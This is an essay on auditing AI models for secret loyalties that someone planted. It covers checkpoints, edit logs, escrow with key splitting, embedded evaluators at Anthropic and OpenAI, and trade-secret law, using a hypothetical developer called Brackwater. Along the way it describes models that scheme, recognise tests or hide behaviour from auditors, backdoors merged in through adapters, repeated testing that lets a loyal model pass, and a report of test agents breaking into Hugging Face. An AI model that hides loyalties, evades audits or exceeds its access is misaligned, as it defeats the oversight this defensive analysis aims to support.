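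The evidence for this is thin. Apollo notes that GPT-5.6 mentions being tested less often than GPT-5.5 did in its experiments, possibly because recognising a test has become too easy to need mentioning. Some findings on Olmo 3 are evidence against it. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. Their error fell from 0.286 early in pretraining to 0.111 in the finished 7-billion-parameter base model, and later training reduced it further. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that the model's explanations of its own behaviour also became more useful for predicting that behaviour. So auditors' tools may work better on later checkpoints even if the model leaves fewer clues. But Apollo is worried about models trained to hide things, and nobody had trained these models to do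 that.

### Does the argument work for a loyalty someone planted?

Apollo discusses secret loyalties only briefly. It expects a loyalty to appear in some of the training data, because somebody has to instil it, and concludes that data inspections could find it. Inspecting the developer's data could reveal biased demonstrations, but it would miss the data behind an adapter that an engineer trained elsewhere, because the developer never had that data.

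Some planted loyalties are easier to see midway through training. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their AuditBench models often revealed a hidden behaviour when asked directly, until further training taught them not to. Anyone with a checkpoint from after the behaviour was planted but before that further training could have found the behaviour by asking about it. A loyalty that came from a biased reward model would probably grow over many training steps. An auditor who suspected a loyalty to Orsel could put the same 1,000 questions to each of Brackwater's checkpoints. If the number of answers favouring Orsel rose from 10 to 30, chance would be unlikely to explain it, and she would know roughly when the rise began.

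But if an engineer finished training the adapter in private before merging it, Brackwater's checkpoints would include no clumsy intermediate version. A scheming model, by contrast, has to learn to hide while its developer is watching. Checkpoint evaluations would find nothing before the engineer's merge, and perhaps nothing after it. Comparing the weights is more promising than testing behaviour here, because the entire change happens between two checkpoints.

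Apollo's gradual approach also relies on the developer more than a loyalty audit should. A developer presumably doesn't want its model to scheme, so it has no strong reason to cheat when it runs an evaluator's tests or picks which data to share. But if a senior executive planted the loyalty, he might be the one choosing which data to share. An auditor should therefore choose the checkpoints herself, preferably at random and without warning, and query them directly.

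### Why decisions matter even when the data are known

Developers constantly find and fix problems during training. Apollo points out that these fixes, taken together, are a form of optimisation. A developer who sees a worrying sign and keeps changing things until it disappears is selecting for models that don't show the sign. Some of those models will no longer have the problem, but others will only have stopped showing it.

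An auditor needs to know how many times this happened because repeated testing gives a loyal model more chances to pass. Suppose a test fails to detect a loyal model 5% of the time, and none of the developer's fixes removes the loyalty. If the developer tests one version, it has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer tests up to 20 versions and releases the first one that passes, the chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming the results are independent. The auditor would see the same passing result in both cases, and even the complete training data for the released version wouldn't show how many earlier versions had failed.

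This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Suppose Brackwater's safety team notices that the model recommends Orsel's funds too often and adds 500 balanced demonstrations about investment, after which the model passes the test. The demonstrations would look like ordinary good practice to an auditor who had only the corpus, but the log would show her that the team added them in response to a warning. She would then know to test the model on subjects they didn't cover, such as Orsel's legal disputes, and might ask why nobody looked for the cause. Apollo draws a similar distinction between dealing with the cause, by repairing a faulty grader and returning to a checkpoint from before the fault, and adding new training to cover up the behaviour.

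Apollo is most concerned about fixes that affect the chain of thought. A developer that finds alarming reasoning can train the model on examples of nicer-sounding reasoning. After enough rounds, this has much the same effect as penalising the model for honest reasoning, and auditors lose one of their better sources of evidence. Nobody yet knows how many such fixes are too many, so for now auditors could use a log to decide where to look, but not whether a model should pass.

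A log of responses to warnings would still be too narrow for a loyalty audit, because the engineer's merge wasn't a response to a warning. The edit log has to cover every change to the weights, and each entry should identify the checkpoints before and after the change, who approved it, and any tests that led to it, including failed ones. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logging, which matters here because an engineer who writes his own entries could leave one out. If Brackwater also keeps the checkpoints, an auditor can go through them in order and ask for an explanation of any change the log doesn't record.

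## Who should hold the artifacts?

An auditor can compare Brackwater's checkpoints with its edit log only if she has access to both. A mandate could give the artifacts to the public, a government regulator, an auditor working on-site at the developer, or an escrow agent. The best arrangement is probably for an auditor to read them on-site while an escrow agent keeps a sealed copy. A regulator is probably a worse choice because its government could be the principal.

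### The public

The great advantage of publishing the artifacts is that anyone can examine them without permission. Xiao and Aranguri were able to find the safety flaw in OLMo 2 because its developer had released the checkpoints and the data. If Brackwater published everything, a journalist or a student could score matched answers with its reward model, and neither the chief executive nor a minister could stop them. The public could find anything in the files that an expert could, but couldn't question the engineers.

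But Brackwater could never take the files back once it had published them. Competitors would learn its methods, and an attacker could use the files to design a loyalty that the company's tests miss. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that transparency alone can't justify trust in the most capable systems, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them. A developer that had to publish its edit log would also have a reason to write very little in it. It makes more sense to publish the auditor's conclusions and an account of what she couldn't see.

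### A government regulator

A regulator can order a developer to hand over things it would rather hide. This matters most if Brackwater's chief executive planted the loyalty, because he could refuse to let an auditor in. A regulator could also collect reward models from many developers and compare Brackwater's with them, whereas an auditor at one company could compare them only with public ones. A regulator's main weakness is that it belongs to a government, which may have interests of its own.

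In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US derivatives markets, sought a similar power over trading software. Its proposed Regulation AT would have required each firm that trades by algorithm to keep a repository of its source code, with a record of who made each material change, when, and why, which is almost exactly an edit log. The firm would also have had to show the code to the CFTC or the Justice Department on request, without a subpoena.

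Trading firms objected that their code was a valuable secret and that the government might not keep it safe. In 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise under which it would need either a subpoena or the approval of its commissioners to obtain the code. It withdrew both versions of the proposal in 2020 and instead issued general risk principles for exchanges, which gave it no special right to source code.

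Much of the dispute was over who could demand the code, but the duty to keep records was lost along with the rest. Legislators who want developers to keep artifacts should write that duty so that it remains in force even if the right to inspect them is lost.

### An auditor at the developer

An auditor who works at the developer can read the artifacts where they are, ask an engineer about a strange log entry, and watch training as it happens. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint couldn't have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. An auditor inside Brackwater could detect an unrecorded merge or a biased reward model if she could choose what to examine. Her main weakness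 is that she depends on the developer for access, and often for money and permission to publish.

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far people can rely on an audit. Higher levels need more access.

| Level | Access relevant to training | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
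| AAL-1 | Queries to several checkpoints; the company's statements about training | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2 | Samples of training logs; parts of the training data | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Weights of all models, training data, detailed logs, authority to examine any system | Compromised monitoring, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
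| AAL-4 | The same, with tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

At AAL-2 an auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that her samples are representative and that the company isn't deceiving her. That may be enough to catch an engineer acting alone, because Brackwater wants to catch him too. If the chief executive planted the loyalty, the auditor would need at least AAL-3, which would let her examine the reward model, the RL environments and any decision about them. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best. Only AAL-4 is meant to withstand a well-resourced opponent who is actively cheating, and they considered it infeasible at the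 time.

They also warn that an accurate audit of one model can still give a wrong picture of the company, because developers keep many variants, including some fine-tuned for a single customer. If Brackwater made a version for one ministry, an audit of the standard model could miss a loyalty in the ministry's version.

The auditor's quality needs checking too. Brundage and colleagues recommend a programme to accredit auditors and an oversight body modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies. At AAL-3, they would also require someone other than the developer to pay the auditor.

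*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access differently, into access to the model, information about it, and time to evaluate it. The lowest level combines black-box access with minimal information. The middle level adds limited access to the model's internals and substantial information, and the highest combines white-box access with comprehensive information. In practice, time can be short, and Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

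This taxonomy was designed for tests of dangerous capabilities, where the main question is what the model can do now. A loyalty audit would need a fourth dimension for how far back into training the auditor can go. An auditor with full white-box access to Brackwater-1 still wouldn't have last month's checkpoint. But structured access, one of the methods Charnock and colleagues discuss, would carry over well. It lets an evaluator use some white-box tools through a controlled interface without getting the weights. Brackwater could offer its reward model and old checkpoints in the same way.

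The auditor could also be an employee. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares in-house auditors, outside firms and mixtures of the two. In-house teams expose fewer secrets but raise more doubts about their independence, even though they report to the board. Such a team might well catch Brackwater's engineer, but it would be much less reassuring in a company whose founder dominates the board.

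### What the companies have done since September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding independent evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Both companies have since given outsiders access, on rather different terms.

Anthropic's first partner was the consultancy Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet govern what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. Anthropic is paying for the work, although *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies also have a joint business group. In an open letter described in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*,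 a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

The arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, goes further. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team's six members have office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what was removed.

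Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture stay off limits. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks of its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it generally tries to share such details when there is a strong enough reason. A loyalty auditor might have one, since someone could hide a backdoor in the architecture.

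OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task: checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, documentation and discussions with staff. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can access reinforcement-learning results with rewards and query intermediate checkpoints. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes an OpenAI statement that adds records of training interventions to the list. METR can sample checkpoints and rollouts from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.

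These are most of the pipeline artifacts a wider mandate would cover, so OpenAI evidently thinks it can share at least some of them safely. But the access has considerable limits. Apollo can examine only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, though not merely because it is unflattering. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

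Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale researchers had warned the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

Staff may also be wary of talking, and an auditor looking for a loyalty that a senior executive planted in a model would depend heavily on engineers who weren't afraid to speak to her. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which reproduces a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this.

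Apollo's pilot investigates whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or the controls on them, which is different from auditing their loyalty. A model that secretly served a senior executive at its developer might never attempt such subversion, because the executive would already have a great deal of control over it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed on 29 September, adds little detail. It encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", but it is voluntary, and CNBC reports that questions about funding, access and reporting remain unanswered. Anthropic and OpenAI both mentioned the accord when they announced their evaluators, but both had already committed to working with one more than two weeks earlier.

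### How escrow would work

An escrow agent would keep a copy of the artifacts that nobody at the developer could alter, so an auditor could examine it later. If Brackwater's chief executive heard about an investigation and had the edit log rewritten, the deposited copy would still contain the original entries. The agent wouldn't detect anything by itself, however. Escrow's main weakness is that nobody opens the deposit without a reason, and if a loyalty is well hidden, auditors may never have one.

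For Brackwater, the process could go like this:

1. Brackwater deposits its training code and settings, reward model, RL environments, sampled rollouts, adapters, checkpoints and edit log. It makes a deposit at regular intervals and on the day of every merge. If it waited until release, an insider would have months to tidy the records.
2. A program computes a fingerprint of each file, called a cryptographic hash. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. Brackwater publishes the fingerprints with their dates, which reveals almost nothing about the contents.
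3. An auditor at Brackwater loads a few of the files to check that they work. Brackwater then encrypts the deposit and sends it to the agent, who stores it but can't read it.
4. Brackwater splits the decryption key between several holders, so that no one of them can open the deposit alone.
5. The holders release their parts of the key only under conditions set in advance. These might be a court order, test results that suggest a loyalty, or a request from Brackwater if it suspects an employee.
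6. The agent keeps the deposit for as long as anyone uses the model or one derived from it, and perhaps for five years afterwards.

A law could also have auditors open a few deposits at random each year. Someone planting a loyalty in a model then couldn't count on the deposit staying sealed just because the model had passed its tests.

The corpus is hard to deposit because of its size. Brackwater's 12 trillion tokens would take up roughly 50 terabytes, about five times as much as its 70 checkpoints. The company could keep the text and deposit only the fingerprints. An auditor would then notice if someone altered or deleted a file, but couldn't recover the original.

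Voting machines offer a precedent. In 2005 North Carolina required manufacturers to deposit their software with an independent agent, including the source code and a list of the programmers who wrote it. Diebold, one of the largest manufacturers, asked a court for protection from penalties because it couldn't deposit other companies' code, such as Microsoft's Windows. The judge dismissed the case, and Diebold left the state's market rather than comply, while its competitor Election Systems & Software stayed. AI developers could raise the same objection about a borrowed base model or a licensed dataset, so a law should specify what they must deposit when they don't own a component. A fingerprint of the component and the supplier's name might be enough if the supplier makes its own deposit.

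Storing voting-system source code did not ensure that anyone reviewed it. In 2007 California's secretary of state commissioned researchers to examine voting systems from three manufacturers, including their source code, and they found serious security flaws in all three. She withdrew her approval and then allowed counties to use the machines only under new conditions.

A lottery fraud shows why the records should be kept for a long time. Eddie Tipton, who worked in information security for an association of American state lotteries, planted code that made the winning numbers predictable on certain dates. About nine years after a 2007 draw in Wisconsin, investigators found the code on the computer that had generated the numbers, which was possible only because the machine still existed.

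### When the government may be the principal

Nevada's Gaming Control Board reviews slot machine software. In the early 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer for the board, used its inspections to install code that made some machines pay out when a player inserted coins in a particular sequence. A government that holds AI artifacts could have a similar problem at a much higher level, because an official who wanted a model to favour his own faction would have no reason to look for that loyalty.

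*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, makes this argument about the US executive branch. Agencies such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation have good reasons to look for loyalties to a developer or a foreign state, but no such reason to look for loyalties to the executive branch itself. The executive branch also has great power over developers because it buys their products, grants export licences for chips and enforces antitrust law. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million.

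The foundation argues that a government could influence a model without giving an order, because companies in heavily regulated industries learn to anticipate what their regulator wants. It also argues that the access a government uses to check a model also lets it shape the model. The commentary's example of open pressure is the Biden administration's effort to get social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation. Lower courts found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing and did not decide whether the effort was unconstitutional.

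The foundation shows that an administration could have the means and a motive to plant a loyalty in an AI model, but it gives no example of a government that has done so. Its claim that the executive branch's evaluations are classified is also too broad, since the Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models in 2025. Still, a mandate has to work under future governments, and each of them would inherit a right to hold artifacts.

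The foundation proposes an evaluator that reports to Congress, either within the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which already audits federal agencies, or in a new body with similar protection from the president. In another version of the argument, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress. The evaluator would test the models that government offices use. Developers might welcome this, because they could truthfully tell an official who wanted a hidden loyalty that somebody would probably find it.

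The GAO is somewhat insulated from politics because its head serves a single 15-year term. But Congress can also be partisan, and it closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by withdrawing its funding. The Constitution also limits how far a legislative agency can enforce the law, so such an agency might have to publish its findings and leave any penalty to the executive branch or the courts. Both versions of the proposal focus on red-teaming, or attacking a model to expose its faults. Auditors have done poorly with only the finished model, so the new body would also need a right to the artifacts.

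Excluding the executive branch completely would be difficult. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 audits would probably need government involvement for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information. Split custody could let a government take part without controlling the artifacts.

Suppose the key is the number 7, and each of three holders gets a share, so that any two can recover the key together. Brackwater picks a random slope, say 5, and calculates 7 + 5x for x = 1, 2 and 3, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The shares are 1, 6 and 0. The first two holders can subtract 1 from 6 to get the slope, 5, and then work back to 7. A holder with only the first share learns nothing about the key, because every key from 0 to 10 would produce that share with some slope. Real systems use much larger numbers but the same method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir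 published in 1979.

The number of shares required involves a trade-off. If it is low, a principal who controls a few holders can open the deposit. If it is high, those same holders can block an investigation. Suppose each of the three holders has a 10% chance of secretly working for the principal, and the chances are independent:

| Shares needed | Chance that the principal can open the deposit | Chance that the principal can block its release |
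|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring two of the three shares is the best compromise, but only if the holders are independent. Three agencies under the same president wouldn't be. A court, a legislative agency and a nonprofit auditor would be better, and for a model that many countries use, at least one holder should be abroad. The government could then hold one share and ask for the deposit like anyone else, but it would need a second holder's agreement to open it and couldn't stop the other two from opening it.

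## Would a wider mandate take companies' trade secrets?

Brackwater can object that its reward model and edit log are trade secrets, no matter who holds them. In the United States, a trade secret can count as property, and the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause forbids the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. A law that made Brackwater publish its artifacts might well violate that clause, but one that let an auditor inspect them in confidence probably wouldn't.

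### What makes information a trade secret

Under both California and federal law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Almost any kind of information can qualify, but specific instructions qualify more easily than general descriptions because a competitor can copy them directly. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, imagines a developer with a new rule for filtering its data. The developer could keep the rule secret and still disclose that it filters its data. Brackwater could likewise say that its reward model scores helpfulness and tone without telling competitors anything new. But if it published the reward model's weights, competitors could use them the same day.

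AI companies depend on trade secrecy more than most companies do. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that weights come from a mathematical process and so lack the human author that copyright requires, and that patents don't cover abstract ideas such as a new algorithm. Much of what makes one model better than another is data curation and know-how, which only trade secret law protects, and that protection ends permanently once the secret is public.

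### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 began to require public summaries of training data. It posted a short disclosure the next day, which it says contains no secrets. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law while the case continued. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three claims.

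xAI's first claim is that AB 2013 takes its property. It says that its datasets' sources, sizes and cleaning methods are trade secrets, which it protects with confidentiality agreements and limits on who can open which files and for how long. Competitors who learned its sources would acquire whatever data they were missing, and the law offers xAI no compensation.

xAI also claims that the law compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. It wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive, and argues that AB 2013 would fail an easier test too, because consumers care how well a model performs and can do little with a list of datasets. Finally, it calls the law unconstitutionally vague. AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset", and xAI says it can't tell whether a high-level summary should be "100 words or 100 pages".

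Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request for an injunction on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) gives the fullest account of his reasons. He agreed that xAI had standing to sue, because it had complied only in part and the state wouldn't rule out enforcement. He also accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets. But xAI had mostly described the industry, and never alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

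xAI's speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information they can use to choose between products. Courts usually apply an intermediate test to such laws, requiring the state to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary. He found it hard to believe xAI's claim that no consumer could use the information, but he had too little evidence to decide whether the law required more disclosure than necessary. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes his conclusion that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", which is less than the likelihood an injunction requires. He considered the vagueness claim premature, and noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

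xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Its opening brief called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July that the law compels "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. Several groups filed briefs on the state's side. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for a relaxed test whenever a law gets accurate information about a product to the public, and says AB 2013 doesn't appear to burden xAI's speech unduly. A brief from AI researchers and two policy organisations, which MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) summarises, says that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without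 basic information about its data.

Three judges heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. According to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026), they seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court hadn't published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). If xAI loses, it can still pursue its case in the lower court with better evidence.

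According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, the speech claim is the most dangerous one for other states, because a broad ruling could undermine New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53. For a mandate that covers pipeline artifacts, the takings claim is at least as important. Existing AI laws avoid that claim mainly because they don't require companies to reveal anything very secret.

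### Could a state demand more and still win?

California won the first round partly because AB 2013 requires so little disclosure and xAI's claims were so general. Neither fact would help a state that ordered Brackwater to publish its reward model. Brackwater could identify a particular file, say what it cost to build, and explain what a competitor would do with it. The vagueness claim would be weaker, since a company either has a reward model or doesn't, but that wouldn't protect the law from the trade-secret claim.

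The main precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Companies had to give the Environmental Protection Agency safety data to register a pesticide, and Monsanto objected to the agency using its data to approve competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed that such data would be kept confidential, so Monsanto could claim a taking for data it submitted in those years. It had no such claim for data it submitted later, because by then it knew the terms.

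Courts first ask whether a law takes property outright, for instance by leaving the owner with no economically beneficial use of it. xAI argues that publishing a trade secret does this because the secret consists only of the right to keep others out. Hattingh knows of no case in which such a claim succeeded for trade secrets. The closest is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette ingredients public. Musser notes that one of the two judges in the majority accepted the argument. The other reached the same result through the ordinary three-factor test from *Penn Central* (1978).

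One factor is the economic damage publication would cause. Publishing checkpoints would do the most damage, since a late checkpoint is nearly as useful as the product. The training code, the reward model and the RL environments would also save a competitor a lot of work. In the corpus, Brackwater's hand-written demonstrations are valuable, but anyone can collect the public web pages. An adapter might be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on what it does. In the edit log, the technical explanations are worth more than the names and dates. Even large losses don't always amount to a taking. In a rent-control case, the Ninth Circuit (2026) observed that it had sometimes found no taking when property lost between 75% and 92.5% of its value, though it said no fixed threshold exists. Much would depend on whether a court compared the loss with the value of the secret, which publication destroys,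 or with the value of Brackwater's whole business.

Courts also ask whether the owner invested reasonably expecting the law to protect the property. xAI says it began developing its secrets in early 2023, a year before AB 2013 was introduced. The law applies to models released since January 2022. A new mandate could avoid most of this problem by covering only training that starts after it passes. Hattingh adds that AI regulation is so new that developers can't claim a settled tradition of going unregulated.

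A state might go further and argue, as in *Monsanto*, that a developer who chooses to sell a model accepts the conditions on selling it. But in 2015 the Supreme Court refused to apply this reasoning to raisin growers, because selling raisins, unlike a licence to sell dangerous pesticides, isn't a special government benefit. A court would have to decide whether selling a language model is such a benefit.

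The last factor is the character of the government's action, which includes what the public gains. xAI says the main beneficiaries of AB 2013 are its competitors. That is doubtful for a vague summary of datasets, but it would be a good argument against publishing training code, since few customers can read it and every competitor can. In *Philip Morris*, the judge who applied the ordinary test said a state needs "more than a possible beneficial effect" to destroy valuable secrets. A state would have trouble meeting that standard because, as far as is publicly known, nobody has yet confirmed a deliberately planted loyalty in a commercial model. A mandate to publish the reward model, training code or checkpoints would therefore be at serious risk in court.

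### What confidential inspection changes

A trade secret remains one when Brackwater shows it to an auditor who must keep it confidential. The company loses little value because its competitors gain nothing. In its motion, xAI complains that AB 2013 gives it no way to mark information as confidential, and contrasts the law with narrower ones under which the state considers the need for disclosure case by case.

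Oregon's drug-price law, which the judges brought up in November, requires manufacturers to send the state a report on their prices and costs. They can designate parts of it as trade secrets, which the state may publish only if the public interest requires it. The state hadn't published any between 2018, when the law passed, and August 2025, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), which upheld the law. Part of the Appeal's *What you don't know can hurt you* explains that the takings claim failed largely because the drug industry challenged the whole law at once, so it had to show that every publication of a secret would be a taking. A single company whose secret the state published might have a better case.

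An on-site auditor raises a separate takings problem. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), on which xAI relies heavily, the Supreme Court held that California took property outright when it gave union organisers a right to enter farms. Brackwater could compare an auditor in its offices to those organisers. But the Court said health and safety inspections will generally not be takings, particularly when they are a condition of a permit. Legislators should therefore make the auditor part of an inspection scheme with a stated safety purpose, instead of giving outsiders a general right to enter.

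Inspection also changes the speech question, though not entirely in the state's favour. The disclosures AB 2013 requires probably count as commercial speech because they inform customers, and showing a reward model only to an auditor does not inform customers. But letting an auditor open an existing file involves much less speech than writing a description of it. Regulators routinely inspect business records, though in 2015 the Supreme Court held that hotels must have a chance to contest a demand for their guest registers before a neutral decision-maker. A mandate could give developers the same chance, as long as they had to preserve the records in the meantime.

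Musser points out that under *Monsanto* a government is safer from a takings claim if it never promises confidentiality, because the promise creates the expectation that a later disclosure would violate. But developers will cooperate more readily if they get a promise. Legislators could promise to keep the artifacts secret and state in advance what the promise doesn't cover, above all the auditor's conclusions. Otherwise Brackwater might claim that its model's loyalty to Orsel was a trade secret, since the loyalty is valuable only while nobody knows about it.

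Musser also recommends a way for companies to claim compensation without challenging the whole law. The pesticide law in *Monsanto* sent disputes about the value of data to arbitration, and the Supreme Court accepted this. The Massachusetts tobacco law had no such procedure.

### Secrets that fit in a sentence

Legal protection doesn't help much if an auditor later takes a job with a competitor and remembers what she saw. Apollo Research distinguishes between secrets that are valuable only in bulk and secrets that someone could state in a sentence. Controlled access protects the first kind, because nobody can memorise a billion weights. It can't protect the second, because the auditor has learned the secret as soon as she has read it. Most of Brackwater's artifacts contain both:

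| Artifact | Valuable in bulk | What an auditor could remember |
|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | The text | Unusual sources, and the proportions of the mix |
| Training code | Working software in 14 repositories | A new loss term or training schedule |
| Reward model | The weights | Which qualities it rewards most |
| RL environments | 40 sets of tasks, tools and graders | An idea for a new kind of task |
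| Adapters | The weights | What each one is for |
| Intermediate checkpoints | The weights | Very little |
| Edit log | Very little | Which changes worked and which failed |

Checkpoints are among the most dangerous artifacts to publish, but they are the easiest to inspect safely if the auditor can't copy the files. Adapters need more care because they are small enough to smuggle out. An auditor can test the reward model without access to its weights, but Brackwater should cap the number of queries because someone with enough of the model's scores could train an imitation.

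The edit log is the smallest artifact and the hardest to protect. It has to cover every change, so a competitor who read it would learn which ideas to copy and which to skip. Brackwater could keep the technical explanations separate from the rest of the log and show them to the auditor only when she had a reason to ask, such as a difference between two checkpoints that the rest of the log didn't explain.

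Some secrets would still get out through auditors. A law could reduce the risk by barring auditors from working for or advising a competitor for a year or two. Anthropic's decision to keep its model architecture from METR's team by default makes sense for a secret that is easy to state, but a loyalty auditor should be able to insist on checking the architecture for backdoors.

### Exemptions and trade agreements

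SB 53 and the RAISE Act both exempt trade secrets from what developers must publish. Under SB 53, a developer that removes something from a published document has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. Hattingh thinks these exemptions make the laws safer in court but create new problems. One obvious problem is that the developer is the first to decide what is secret. A wider mandate should exempt trade secrets only from publication. If it also exempted them from inspection, Brackwater could withhold nearly everything in the table.

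The EU's AI Act already lets regulators obtain trade secrets in confidence. Article 78 requires the Commission, and others who help apply the act, to keep what they learn confidential, explicitly including trade secrets and source code. A developer therefore can't refuse a valid request merely because the answer is secret. The EU's directive on trade secrets also allows laws that require companies to reveal secrets to the authorities in the public interest.

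Trade agreements are a less obvious obstacle. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement bars its members from demanding the source code of software owned by a company from another member, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of selling or using the software. The clause protects only foreign companies, so an American developer couldn't use it against California but might use it against Canada. Regulators and courts may still require a company to preserve its code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection or court case, with safeguards against leaks.

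That exception would cover an inspection of Brackwater's training code after a suspicious test result. It fits less well with a rule that every developer must deposit its code with a private escrow agent, because such a rule isn't tied to a specific investigation and the agent isn't a regulator. A government could reduce the conflict by having developers keep sealed copies themselves, publish fingerprints of them, and deliver the copies only when a regulator opens a case. A dishonest executive could then destroy the copies, although the fingerprints would show that they had existed.

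The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Japan, Canada and the UK, has a similar clause without the explicit exception for investigations. But the clause covers only mass-market software, excludes software used for critical infrastructure, and allows governments to require changes to code to make it comply with the law. The agreement's general exceptions also cover some measures, such as those needed to enforce laws against fraud. Brackwater sells to banks and government departments, so it might not be able to rely on the clause.

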